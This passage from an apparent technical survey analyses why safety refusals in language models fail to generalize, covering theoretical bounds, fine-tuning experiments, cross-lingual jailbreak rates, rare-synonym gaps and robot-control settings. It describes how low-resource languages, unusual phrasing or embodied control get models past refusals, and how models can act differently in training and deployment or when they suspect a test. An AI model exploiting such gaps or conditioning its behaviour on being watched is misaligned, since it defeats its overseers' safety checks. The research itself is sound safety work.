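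The third factor is how far fine-tuning has to move the model. In the earlier example of coverage in preference training, a reference model that refused 1% of harmful requests needed 50 times as many pairs as one that refused half of them. Which of these models a developer starts with depends more on what the pretraining corpus contains about harmful subjects than on its size.

### Separating phrasing from concept

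Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, model what an LLM learns about harmful subjects in pretraining and how much of it remains after safety training. They split each prompt into a concept $c$, which is the subject (such as a tutorial on making a cake), and a query $q$, which is the phrasing around it (such as "Tell me how to"). An attacker may change the phrasing but not the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which responses are possible, and they count a concept as harmful only if it leads mostly to harmful responses under every phrasing. Whether to refuse then depends only on $c$, so a change of phrasing is always a covariate shift.

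Let $\alpha$ be the share of pretraining prompts with a harmful concept. Let $L$ be the model's average error, measured as the total variation distance between its distribution of responses and the true one, which runs from 0 to 1. This average has two parts:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{harm}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{rest}}.$$

Since $L_{\text{rest}}$ cannot be negative, $L_{\text{harm}}\le L/\alpha$. To limit $L$ itself, Su and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a distribution over trained models and grows with its distance from a distribution chosen before training. With $\hat L$ for the error on $n$ training prompts and KL for that distance, the result is

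$$L_{\text{harm}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\hat L+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\,\right].$$

The factor $1/\alpha$ is the density ratio for a target made up only of harmful concepts. Su and colleagues conclude that a model that has learned its corpus well will also reproduce the harmful material in it.

Their estimates don't support this conclusion for harmful concepts. They take the distance KL to be about the number of parameters and $n$ to be more than $10^{10}$. For a model with a billion parameters, the square root is then about 0.22, which is an informative limit on the average error, as they claim. But their only figure for $\alpha$ comes from Llama 2's developers, who classed about 0.2% of their documents as harmful. Dividing 0.22 by 0.002 gives a bound of about 112, when no error can exceed 1. Even with no training error, $\alpha$ would have to be above 22% for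 the bound to fall below 1. Su and colleagues call 0.2% an extremely loose lower bound, because the classifier scored documents line by line and could miss harmful instructions made up of harmless-looking steps, but a share above 22% would still be surprising.

Safety prompts make up 5.1% of the Instruct fine-tuning set, so by the same arithmetic, a guarantee about the average error is about 20 times weaker for safety prompts alone. If only 0.1% of safety prompts had unusual formats, as in the earlier worked example, the guarantee would be almost 20,000 times weaker for that group.

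### Whether safety training can remove harmful responses

Su and colleagues then ask what happens after safety training. For one harmful concept, they list all the responses a model could give and treat the probabilities of those responses as a point in space. The point is in the harmful zone if the harmful responses have a total probability of at least $p$, a small threshold. By changing the phrasing, an attacker can move the point up to a distance $\epsilon$ towards this zone. They prove that the attacker succeeds with probability at least

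$$1-\gamma_s\big[1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $a_\epsilon$ grows with $\epsilon$ and with the number of harmful responses. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training concentrates models outside the attacker's reach, compared with choosing a list of probabilities uniformly at random.

Random choice is a very pessimistic baseline. With ten harmful responses, ten safe ones and a threshold of 1%, fewer than one in $10^{15}$ random lists would be safe, even without an attacker. Safety training, by contrast, is meant to concentrate probability on safe responses. If it puts every model beyond the attacker's reach, $\gamma_s$ is so large that the bound falls to zero or below, and no phrasing produces a jailbreak. The theorem therefore shows that jailbreaks are unavoidable only if training falls short of this.

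The argument also depends heavily on Su and colleagues' assumption that safety training leaves harmful responses among those the model can give. They have good reason to assume this, because changing how tokens are sampled can draw harmful responses out of safety-trained models, and the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model never lowers a response's probability to zero. But a probability above zero can still be far below the threshold for a successful attack. If harmful responses had a total probability of one in a billion under every phrasing, they would still be possible, but no attacker in their theoretical model could succeed.

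They propose changing the reference, which requires no additional preference data. For harmful prompts only, they compare the model in training with the reference model's response to a safer version of the prompt, which begins with an instruction to follow community guidelines and ethical standards. Compared with ordinary DPO, this lowered the average success rate across eleven kinds of attack from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. Helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. Adding the instruction to every prompt made safety worse.

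### Learning the words and learning when to use them

To refuse well, a model has to learn both how to word a refusal and which prompts to refuse. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that the wording is very easy to learn. They fine-tuned a model on harmful and harmless prompts and compared three kinds of response to the harmful ones: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, and a safe response written for each prompt. Within about 100 training steps, the model reproduced the fixed refusal almost word for word, including on harmful prompts held out of training. It learned the unrelated sentence just as quickly.

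This is weak evidence that the model had learned a boundary between harmful and harmless requests. The test measured word overlap on harmful prompts only, so a model that gave the same refusal to every prompt would have done equally well. The held-out prompts also came from the same data set as the training prompts, so success on them shows that the refusal extends to new examples from the source distribution, but not that it extends to a new language or format.

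The model may already have had the information needed to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations before it began its response. The classifier separated the two groups of prompts with about 99.7% accuracy in the base model and in both fine-tuned versions they checked. However, the two groups came from different data sets, so the classifier may have relied on differences in subject or style.

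A better test of the boundary used XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that look sensitive and 200 unsafe ones written as contrasts. A model trained on fixed refusals refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones. A model trained on responses written for each prompt refused 75.5% and 9.6%. The wording of the training responses made almost no difference to how often the model refused each kind of prompt, and the harm gap, which is the difference between the two rates, was about 0.67 with fixed refusals and 0.66 with written responses.

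The wording did affect how probable the refusal was under the base model. The fixed refusal had a loss of 6.74, or an average probability of about 0.1% per token, while the prompt-specific responses had a loss of 1.23, or about 29% per token. The fixed refusal also produced a gradient eight times as large, which is consistent with how fast the model learned it. This comparison does not isolate the effect of low probability, because the responses also differ in length and in how closely they relate to the prompt.

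Zhang and colleagues call fixed refusals an outlier mode, a narrow set of responses that the model would otherwise rarely produce. Refusals in released models are also narrow. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common five-word opening for 1,000 ordinary prompts appeared in only about 1% of responses. An outlier mode has low density among outputs, whereas the coverage gap concerns inputs with low density. Even a common prompt can have a refusal that the base model would almost never write.

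They expected outlier refusals to be easy to lose as well as to learn. To test this, they fine-tuned three base models on 9,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmful responses to a separate set of harmful requests. Perplexity measures how improbable the fine-tuned model's safety responses are under the original model, and lower values indicate more natural text.

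| Model | Safety responses in training | Perplexity | Harmful after safety training | Harmful after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 5.4 | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Written for each prompt | 2.5 | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 30.0 | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Written for each prompt | 2.8 | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 38.4 | 41.9% | 79.8% |
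| Llama-3-8B | Written for each prompt | 3.6 | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Every model ended up safer with prompt-specific responses than with fixed ones, but the evidence that prompt-specific responses are harder to forget is mixed. The harmful share rose by 26 points with prompt-specific responses and 38 with fixed ones for Llama, and by 60 and 63 for Mistral. For Qwen, it rose slightly more with prompt-specific responses. Lower perplexity correlated with better retention within each model (0.49 to 0.67), but the correlation across all the models together was only 0.28. The clearest evidence that prompt-specific responses are harder to forget comes from further training on mathematics, after which Llama's refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with prompt-specific ones.

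These losses are not a covariate shift, because the test prompts were the same before and after. A model can stop refusing prompts that its safety data covered well. Further training does not always have this effect. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data have no safety category, yet that stage lowered the average safety score of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model only from 89.9 to 87.6, and the Think model's score rose from 67.7 to 70.7. The general chat data may have included some safety prompts.

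### Amount and variety of safety data

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, results also varied widely when the amount of safety data stayed the same. Each model saw 1,000 harmful prompts, so the size gap was constant for any given model. The researchers tried nine versions of the safe responses, and some versions put other text first to teach the model to change course partway through an answer. Right after safety training, the share of harmful responses ranged from 10.5% to 35.9% for Mistral and from 35.1% to 77.4% for Llama. The worst results all came from versions that put other text before a fixed refusal.

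Experiments on whole training mixes suggest that adding safety data does little harm to other abilities. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training after pretraining, tested removing the safety examples from its fine-tuning mix and concluded that they were largely independent of the rest. It also found that adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in CoCoNot, helped to prevent over-refusal. The Olmo 3 developers added up to 100,000 safety examples to a general mix of the same size. The average score on other tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9 in the Think experiments and fell from 29.0 to 27.0 in the Instruct experiments, where one coding score dropped from 23.2 to 14.0. Neither average included a test of refusals, so these results are better evidence of how safety data affects other abilities than of how much safety data a model needs.

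The distinction between phrasing and concept helps explain when variety matters more than quantity. Covering every combination of 1,000 harmful concepts and 50 languages takes 50,000 examples. If the model can learn the concepts and the languages separately, about 1,050 could be enough, with every concept included once in English and one example in each language. A dataset of 50,000 different concepts, all in English, would have the same ratio of pretraining data to safety data as the full set of combinations, but it would provide no direct evidence about the other languages.

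Translation is an easy way to add combinations of request and language. NVIDIA's multilingual data for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) include machine translations of English fine-tuning examples, with samples in the wrong language filtered out. If safety examples are among those translated, the safety data cover more languages without anyone having to invent new harmful requests. The model's safety data also follow an explicit policy for how to respond, which makes the examples more consistent. Consistent examples are easier to fit with a short rule, so fewer could be needed.

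### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can also narrow the gap by teaching refusals during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a data set built from web pages that a classifier had given one of the two highest harm scores. A language model turned each page into a dialogue in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines constructively. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations such as "student" and "teacher".

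Ordinary safety sets contain the harmful requests that their writers thought of or collected. RefuseWeb takes its subjects from the pretraining text, so subjects that are common there should also be common among the refusals. In the definition of the coverage gap, $P$ is then high for many harmful subjects where $D$ is high. Changing the speakers' names makes it harder for the model to tie refusal to one chat format. But the examples are all dialogues and the source pages are in English, so harmful tasks for a robot arm or requests in Amharic would still be missing, however many pages the researchers converted.

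Removing harmful pages from the pretraining corpus also narrows the gap, by lowering $D$. A model that never learned how to make a weapon has less need to refuse requests for instructions. This works less well for knowledge with many legitimate uses, such as chemistry or computer security, and a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that safe text alone is not enough and proposes adding regular reflections on safety to pretraining.

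Pretraining text can influence a model's behaviour even when it contains no refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that descriptions of AI systems in the corpus can be self-fulfilling, for better or worse. If so, some of a model's tendency to refuse or comply exists before safety training begins, and the number of safety examples only partly explains how it responds to prompts they don't cover.

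## How pretrained features change the prediction

The classical bounds describe a learner with no prior training, which must learn which prompts are alike from the safety data alone. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, whose activations may already place an English request for a phishing email close to the same request in Swahili, although the two texts share almost no words. If refusal depends on those activations, the relevant shift is the difference between the model's activations on safety prompts and its activations on deployment prompts.

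### Measuring the shift in the model's features

A feature map $\phi$ turns each prompt $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, such as the activations in one layer of the model. Let $P_\phi$ and $Q_\phi$ be the distributions of these vectors for safety prompts and deployment prompts. In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a version of the divergence bound for rules that see only the vectors. In the notation of the general bound, it is

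$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+\tfrac12\,d(P_\phi,Q_\phi)+\lambda_\phi ,$$

where $\lambda_\phi$ is the joint error for such rules.

Pretrained features that discard detail lower the divergence between training and deployment prompts, because fewer differences remain to detect, but they can also map prompts that need different responses to the same vector. If 30% of the prompts at one vector should be refused and the rest answered, any rule based only on that vector errs on at least 30% of them.

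Ben-David and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with taggers, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained the taggers on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on biomedical abstracts, using three feature maps.

| Features | Training loss | Estimated divergence (0 to 2) | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
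| Random mixtures of them | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Learned from unlabelled text of both kinds | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original three million features, a classifier could tell financial from biomedical text with an error rate of about 5%. Random mixtures of those features raised that rate to about 44%, but they also destroyed the information needed for tagging. The third map gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so it is the closest of the three to pretraining. It had the lowest tagging error, as the theory suggests. But between the original features and the third map, the divergence fell by a factor of more than eight while the tagging error fell by less than four percentage points, so the divergence is a poor guide to how much better features will help.

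The theorem also requires a feature map that stays fixed while the rule learns from labelled examples. A classifier trained on top of a frozen model meets this requirement. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the features too, and all-English safety data could change them differently for English and Swahili text.

Even good features can leave the response to a new language undetermined. Suppose the model computes a harm score, which is 1 for harmful English prompts, 0.6 for harmful Swahili prompts and 0 for harmless prompts in both languages. Safety training in English sets a cut-off above which the model refuses. Cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 both fit the English data perfectly, but the first refuses every harmful Swahili prompt and the second refuses none. If half the prompts in each language are harmful, half the divergence is 50 points, compared with 100 for the raw text. The bound on the Swahili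 error then equals the actual error of the worse cut-off. The lower score for harmful Swahili prompts resembles the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found in real models.

The example assumes that the refusal rule uses only the harm score. But activations also encode a prompt's language, and a classifier using all the activations could probably tell Swahili from English almost perfectly, which would bring the divergence back near its maximum. Shared features therefore help only to the extent that the learned refusal rule ignores the other features.

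Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) worked out which shifts increase a regression's error in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*. Let $s_i$ and $r_i$ be the variances of the training and test inputs along direction $i$. The error of ordinary linear regression is proportional to the average of $r_i/s_i$. With training variances of 4 and 0.25, this average is 1 if there is no shift and about 8 if the test inputs swap the two variances. If the test variances are 4.2 and 0.05, it falls to about 0.6, so a shift towards directions along which the training inputs varied a lot reduces the error. English safety data vary widely in subject, which helps to determine how refusal should depend on the subject, but they hardly vary along whatever directions distinguish Amharic from English.

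Tripuraneni and colleagues extend the analysis to networks with a random, untrained hidden layer. They prove that adding features beyond the number needed to fit the data never increases the error under shift. Larger models may therefore transfer better, even though more of their possible parameter settings fit the safety data. The proof assumes that inputs are normally distributed and that the rule linking inputs to correct outputs is the same in training and deployment. Random features are also only a crude approximation of pretrained ones.

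### When matching features raises the error

Training the features until nobody can tell safety prompts from deployment prompts can go wrong, even though the representation bound seems to suggest it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how with an example on a line. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 should be refused. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 should be refused. A rule that refuses everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either set.

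Now suppose the feature map moves source inputs up by 1 and target inputs down by 1. Both then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their features match. But the inputs that call for refusal are those above 0.5 in the source and those below 0.5 in the target. Any rule based on these features is wrong about each point in exactly one of the two distributions, so its source and target errors add up to 100%, and a learner that fits the source perfectly gets every target input wrong.

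The original inputs satisfied the covariate shift assumption because no input had two right answers, but the features violate it completely. A developer who assumes covariate shift for prompts therefore cannot assume it also holds for the activations those prompts produce.

A difference in the share of harmful prompts causes trouble as well. Suppose half the safety prompts are harmful but only 1% of deployment prompts are. If the features have the same distribution in both cases, the model refuses the same share of prompts in both. A model that correctly refuses half the safety prompts must then refuse half the deployment prompts, so at least 49% of its responses in deployment are wrong. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also covers partial matches:

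$$R_P(f)+R_Q(f)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\big(J_Y-J_\phi\big)^2 .$$

Here $J_Y$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1, between the mix of right answers in the source and in the target, and $J_\phi$ is the same distance between their features. The bound applies when $J_Y$ is at least as large as $J_\phi$. In the example $J_Y$ is about 0.53, so perfectly matched features give a total error of at least 14%. This bound is weaker than the 49% from direct counting, and Zhao and colleagues accept that their bound is often not the tightest. In their experiments on three sets of digit images, a network trained to match features gained accuracy on the target within ten iterations, then slowly lost some of that accuracy while its accuracy on the source kept rising.

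Matching individual prompts with their translations avoids most of this problem, because both usually have the same right answer. But it requires parallel text, which is scarce where it would help most. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) had 371 sentence pairs available for Swahili and 264 for Javanese.

### Instruction following also starts from small English sets

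Pretrained features cast doubt on the idea that refusals are narrow because safety sets are small. Developers also use small sets, often mostly in English, to teach instruction following, and it generalizes widely.

In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on 10,000 English examples, then repeated the training with up to 5,000 examples added in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. The 35-billion-parameter model trained only on English did about as well across languages as the multilingual versions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the extra languages narrowed the gap to English by 6.8% on instruction following, and nearly all of that gain came from the first 400 examples per language. Mathematical reasoning needed about 13 times as much data. Performance in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which were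 absent from the training data, improved alongside performance in the other languages but did not catch up with it in the smaller model.

Other results support this. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) cites an experiment in which adding only 40 non-English examples produced instruction following as good as training in a single language. In *XL-Suite* (2025), a model tuned on 8,000 instructions matched or slightly beat the same model tuned on two million. Preferences also transfer between languages. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model in one language and used it to align models in others. People preferred the aligned models to unaligned ones in up to slightly over 70% of comparisons. A reward model from a different language sometimes worked better than one from the same language.

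Capabilities transfer unevenly. *XL-Suite* reports the largest gains in languages the model was pretrained on. On MASSIVE, which tests whether a model can extract details from short commands, *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment* finds that multilingual fine-tuning clearly outperforms English-only fine-tuning. But the size of the fine-tuning set explains little of this. Ten thousand English examples are far fewer than the safety prompts in Olmo 3's Instruct data.

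### Refusals in the same languages

To compare refusal with instruction following fairly, we need results for both in the same languages. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages. Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.4% of them in English, 3.8% in Arabic and 7.9% in Korean. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9%, 6.1% and 29.2%. Refusals weakened, especially in Korean, but most carried over. Most refusals did not carry over to Yoruba, where Gemma complied with 56.6% of the prompts and Llama with 82.9%.

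None of the instruction-following results above covers Yoruba or any other language with as little text online, so part of the apparent contrast comes from comparing different languages. These were also finished models, so their developers may have trained some of the non-English refusals directly, which would make refusals seem to transfer better than they do.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added three languages and tested Qwen2.5-14B. The separation score in the table compares how close each prompt's activations are to those of prompts of the same kind, harmful or harmless, with how close they are to those of the other kind. A score of 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and 0 means they overlap.

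| Language | Complied with harmful prompts | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Compliance broadly rises as separation falls, as an account based on feature shift would predict. Belarusian is closely related to Russian and has more digital resources than Bashkir or Tajik, so a model can plausibly read it better. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since Tajik has about eight times as many as Bashkir.

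Separation doesn't fully explain whether a model complies with harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues found that Llama separated harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German (0.32 against 0.22), yet it complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Two groups can be well separated while both lie on the "comply" side of the boundary, as in the example with a cut-off of 0.7.

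The compliance figures also count every non-refusal, including confused responses. In Belarusian, Ivanova reports a baseline compliance rate of 24% but an attack success rate of 16%. The difference could be larger in Bashkir and Tajik, which the model may write less well. Some of these prompts may therefore fall outside the coverage gap.

### Why refusals might transfer less well

One possible explanation is that compliance is already likely after pretraining. Web text contains many questions followed by answers, in many languages, so a few thousand examples are enough to make answering the normal response. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed refusal is much less likely than an answer under the base model. On this view, the broad generalization of instruction following is part of the problem, because English examples also make the model helpful in Arabic and Swahili, and refusals then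 have to generalize to those languages too.

Training against a habit from pretraining can still transfer widely. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used 24,576 English preference pairs to make base models less likely to continue a text with insults or obscenity. They then sampled 25 continuations of each prompt in 17 languages. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for the multilingual model mGPT and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3. Although pretraining had made toxic text likely, both models produced less of it after preference tuning, even in languages absent from the preference data.

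Li and colleagues traced toxic text in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 feed-forward neurons. These neurons responded to toxic prompts in many languages and promoted words with similar meanings across languages, which helps explain why training the model in English to be less toxic also made them less active in other languages. Toxicity fell more in languages whose sentences the model represented much like their English translations (correlation 0.73). It fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

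Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which training to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can avoid toxic words by making them less likely in every context, whereas its refusals have to depend on whether the request is harmful, or it will refuse everything. The second possible answer is therefore that refusal relies on recognizing harm, which transfers less well than general helpfulness.

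There is also evidence against a strong form of this answer. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a model that was tuned only on English data about hate speech but also improved at hate-speech tasks in other languages. Some of that improvement may have little to do with recognizing hate, because before tuning the model often translated the text into English without being asked, which lowered its scores. Aziz and colleagues found a harm signal that was weaker but still present, which also counts against the strong form.

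Both answers are probably partly right. The model may still detect harm when the signal is weaker, but the signal can fall below the level that triggers a refusal, and the model then follows the instruction as it was tuned to do. Suppose harm scores follow a normal distribution and the average harmful English prompt lies two standard deviations above the cut-off. The model refuses 97.7% of such prompts. If another language lowers every score by two standard deviations, it refuses 50%, and if by three, 16%. Researchers usually grade instruction following on a scale, so a comparable loss of signal may appear only as slightly worse answers.

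If the signal is present but too weak, training that strengthens it should restore refusals without making the model cautious about everything. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports a similar result. Its method tunes only the parts of the model that contribute to safety in several languages. In examples from three less-resourced languages, the tuned model refused harmful prompts that the base model had answered, while its refusal rate on harmless requests stayed close to the base model's.

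Training a model to reason from a written safety policy might also narrow the difference. The model would identify the rule that applies and follow it, so refusing would become a form of instruction following and could generalize as widely as other instruction following. This would help a model that recognizes the harm but doesn't act on it, but it would help less if the model fails to recognize the harm, because no rule would seem to apply. To test this directly, one could train two copies of a model on the same English prompts, one with short refusals and the other with reasoning from the policy, and compare their harm gaps in languages absent from their safety training.

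### A refusal that missed a synonym

It is often unclear what a released model's safety data contained. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by creating a gap in safety training themselves. The title refers to models that can draw something but not describe it. When they asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce famous film posters from memory, its images failed about 6% of their requirements, while its written descriptions failed 45%.

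The safety experiment used Janus-Pro, a 7-billion-parameter model that produces both text and images, with pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. The model was first trained to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten Google search results. It was then trained to refuse 110 requests for pictures of feet, including some with deliberate misspellings, and to accept 110 other requests. None of the refusal examples used the rare phrase.

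The model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the rare phrase. It never refused the unrelated requests in the test, so it had not become generally cautious. It could still draw feet when the researchers forced it to begin an image. The result meets both conditions for a coverage gap, because the model kept the ability and the safety data did not include the rare phrase.

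The refusal rate averaged 24% but varied widely between training runs. In two of the three runs, the model never refused the rare phrase, so in the third it must have refused about 70% of the time. All three runs used the same recipe and the same kinds of prompt, and differed only in the random seed. A theory based only on the source and target distributions predicts the same result for every run.

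The experiment also makes it harder to define a single distance between prompts. "Feet" and "secondary balance units" are close for drawing, because both lead to the same pictures, but in at least two runs they were far apart for deciding whether to refuse. Aerni and colleagues found the same kind of difference in models that they trained to draw 600 invented people by name. The models drew features such as hair and eye colour accurately, but answered multiple-choice questions about those features barely better than chance. Whether two prompts are close depends on which output uses the features, so a distance that predicts a model's abilities may not predict its refusals.

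### The same request through a robot arm

Moving from chat to robot control changes how a model acts as well as the input it receives. The drop in refusals that Sun and colleagues reported in October 2026 is even steeper when the two conditions are more closely matched. The models refused 84% of the time when a text prompt put them in charge of a robot, listed the objects on the table and asked for a plan, but 18% of the time when they had the same list and actually moved the arm.

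The difference was greatest for three tasks in which the danger comes from the objects rather than the wording. When asked in text, the models refused to put compressed air on a burner in 51 of 70 samples, a screwdriver in a toaster in 53, and a lithium power bank in water in 68. When they controlled the arm and had the same list, they refused none of these tasks.

The drop also occurred when six of the models controlled a physical robot, so simulation does not explain it. When they set the position of the gripper, they refused in 18% of 612 trials, close to the 19% in simulation. When three of them controlled the joints directly, they refused in 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation.

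Transcripts from the physical robot point to several causes, and only some of them fit the coverage-gap account. Sometimes the models failed to recognize objects, and sometimes they identified them but did not work out the consequences. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials with gripper control and still tried to mix them in 18 of those. In the 174 runs where models complied with the burner task, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raise these dangers when asked in text. They had the knowledge but did not use it when acting through the arm. Finally, in three attempts GPT-5.6 Sol recognized the doll as a doll and stabbed it anyway.

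If the feature map represented only the meaning of the task, it would place the text and robot versions close together, and refusals should transfer. They don't, which suggests that the features behind refusal also depend on the setting, or that the model works out the danger only when its task is to write about it.

Robot control reduced refusals for the toaster but increased them for the doll. Both Claude models complied with every ordinary text request about stabbing the doll, yet models controlling the arm refused the doll task most often. Of the 69 refusals on the physical robot that came before any movement, 35 were made because the doll might be a real infant. The camera images raised this doubt, which the word "doll" had ruled out in the text requests. A single distance between chat and robot control cannot predict changes in opposite directions.

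### Cues that separate training from deployment

A model can also learn to behave differently in training and deployment even when the tasks are identical. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built such a case with multiple-choice science questions in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). Each question came in two versions that differed only in a tag at the start, A or B. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers questions with tag A and refuses those with tag B, while Bob does the opposite. The resulting model behaved like each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either tag.

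They then applied reinforcement learning to questions with tag A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to 63% under tag A and fell to zero under tag B. The model still contained the answers, but it now always responded as Alice. Training on tag B had the opposite effect.

Data density does not explain this failure, because the model had seen equal numbers of questions with each tag before reinforcement learning. If examples with tag A were merely uninformative about tag B, accuracy under tag B should have stayed at 40%. Similarity of meaning does not explain the failure either, since every question with tag B has an identical counterpart with tag A. The divergence bound still holds, but only because a rule based on the tag can separate the two distributions perfectly, which makes the bound useless.

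The researchers explain the result by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where a policy is a way of responding to each kind of prompt. Policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns an average reward $r_i$ on the training prompts. If training adjusts only the weights, those of all policies with less than the highest reward shrink towards zero. For two policies $i$ and $j$ that share the highest reward $r^*$,

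$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)\,(r^*-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. Whichever of the two starts with more weight pulls further ahead.

The policies "refuse harmful requests everywhere" and "refuse harmful requests in chat" earn the same reward on chat prompts. Safety training in chat cannot favour the first, so which one the model learns depends on which was more likely before that training.

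Adding more settings to the training data may extend good behaviour only to those settings. One experiment used six tags and twenty policies, each a policy of answering under three of the tags. Training on tags A, D and F raised accuracy to about 60% under those three and reduced it to zero under the others. In another version, the tags were years, and the model at first mostly followed a policy of refusing questions dated after 2024. Training on questions dated 2025 and then 2026 moved the cut-off forward each time, but accuracy on questions dated 2027 stayed at zero.

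Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put these policies into the model, so the experiments show that such failures can happen, not that they are common. The main result also held for three other small or medium-sized models, and when two different sets of questions replaced the tags. Frontier models do have cues they could use, since they can often tell a test from real use. Sun and colleagues note that if models refuse more when they suspect a test, their robot experiments may overstate how often the same models would refuse in practice.

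## What models do in low-density regions

A bound on the error rate doesn't show which way a model errs. If half the prompts in some format are harmful and the bound allows a 50% error rate, the model might answer every prompt or refuse every prompt. Predicting which it will do requires a theory of extrapolation, an account of what a trained network computes in low-density regions, where it has few or no training examples. One theory is that networks continue the last trend in their data, and the other is that they return to a constant answer.

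### Continuing the last trend

Many networks alternate linear layers with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend forever, so the formula fitted at the edge of the data also applies to every input beyond it.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates extrapolation beyond the training data with a network that learns $x^2$ from inputs between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 at the upper edge, so beyond it the network follows the line $6x-9$. At $x=6$ this gives 27 instead of 36, and the error grows without limit as $x$ increases. Continuing the trend works only when the true rule is also made of straight pieces and the training data include every corner. For example, a ReLU network that learns $|x|$ from data on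 both sides of zero extrapolates almost perfectly.

Suppose a network computes a score and refuses a prompt when the score is positive. If the score's trend at the edge of the safety data continues beyond it, scores become more extreme further from the data, and the model is confident whether it is right or wrong. If the oddest prompts in the safety data were mostly attacks, the score may rise with oddness, and the model will refuse even odder prompts that are harmless. If the score was falling at the edge, the model will answer even odder prompts that are harmful.

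### Returning to the best constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern for inputs with many dimensions, such as images and text. As inputs moved away from the training data, the outputs often moved towards a single value. It was close to the optimal constant solution, the answer with the lowest average training loss for a network that ignores its input:

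$$c^*=\arg\min_c\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(c,y_i).$$

The experiments covered eight data sets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data, much as one estimates the divergence between two distributions. The more accurate this classifier was, the closer the network's outputs came to the constant.

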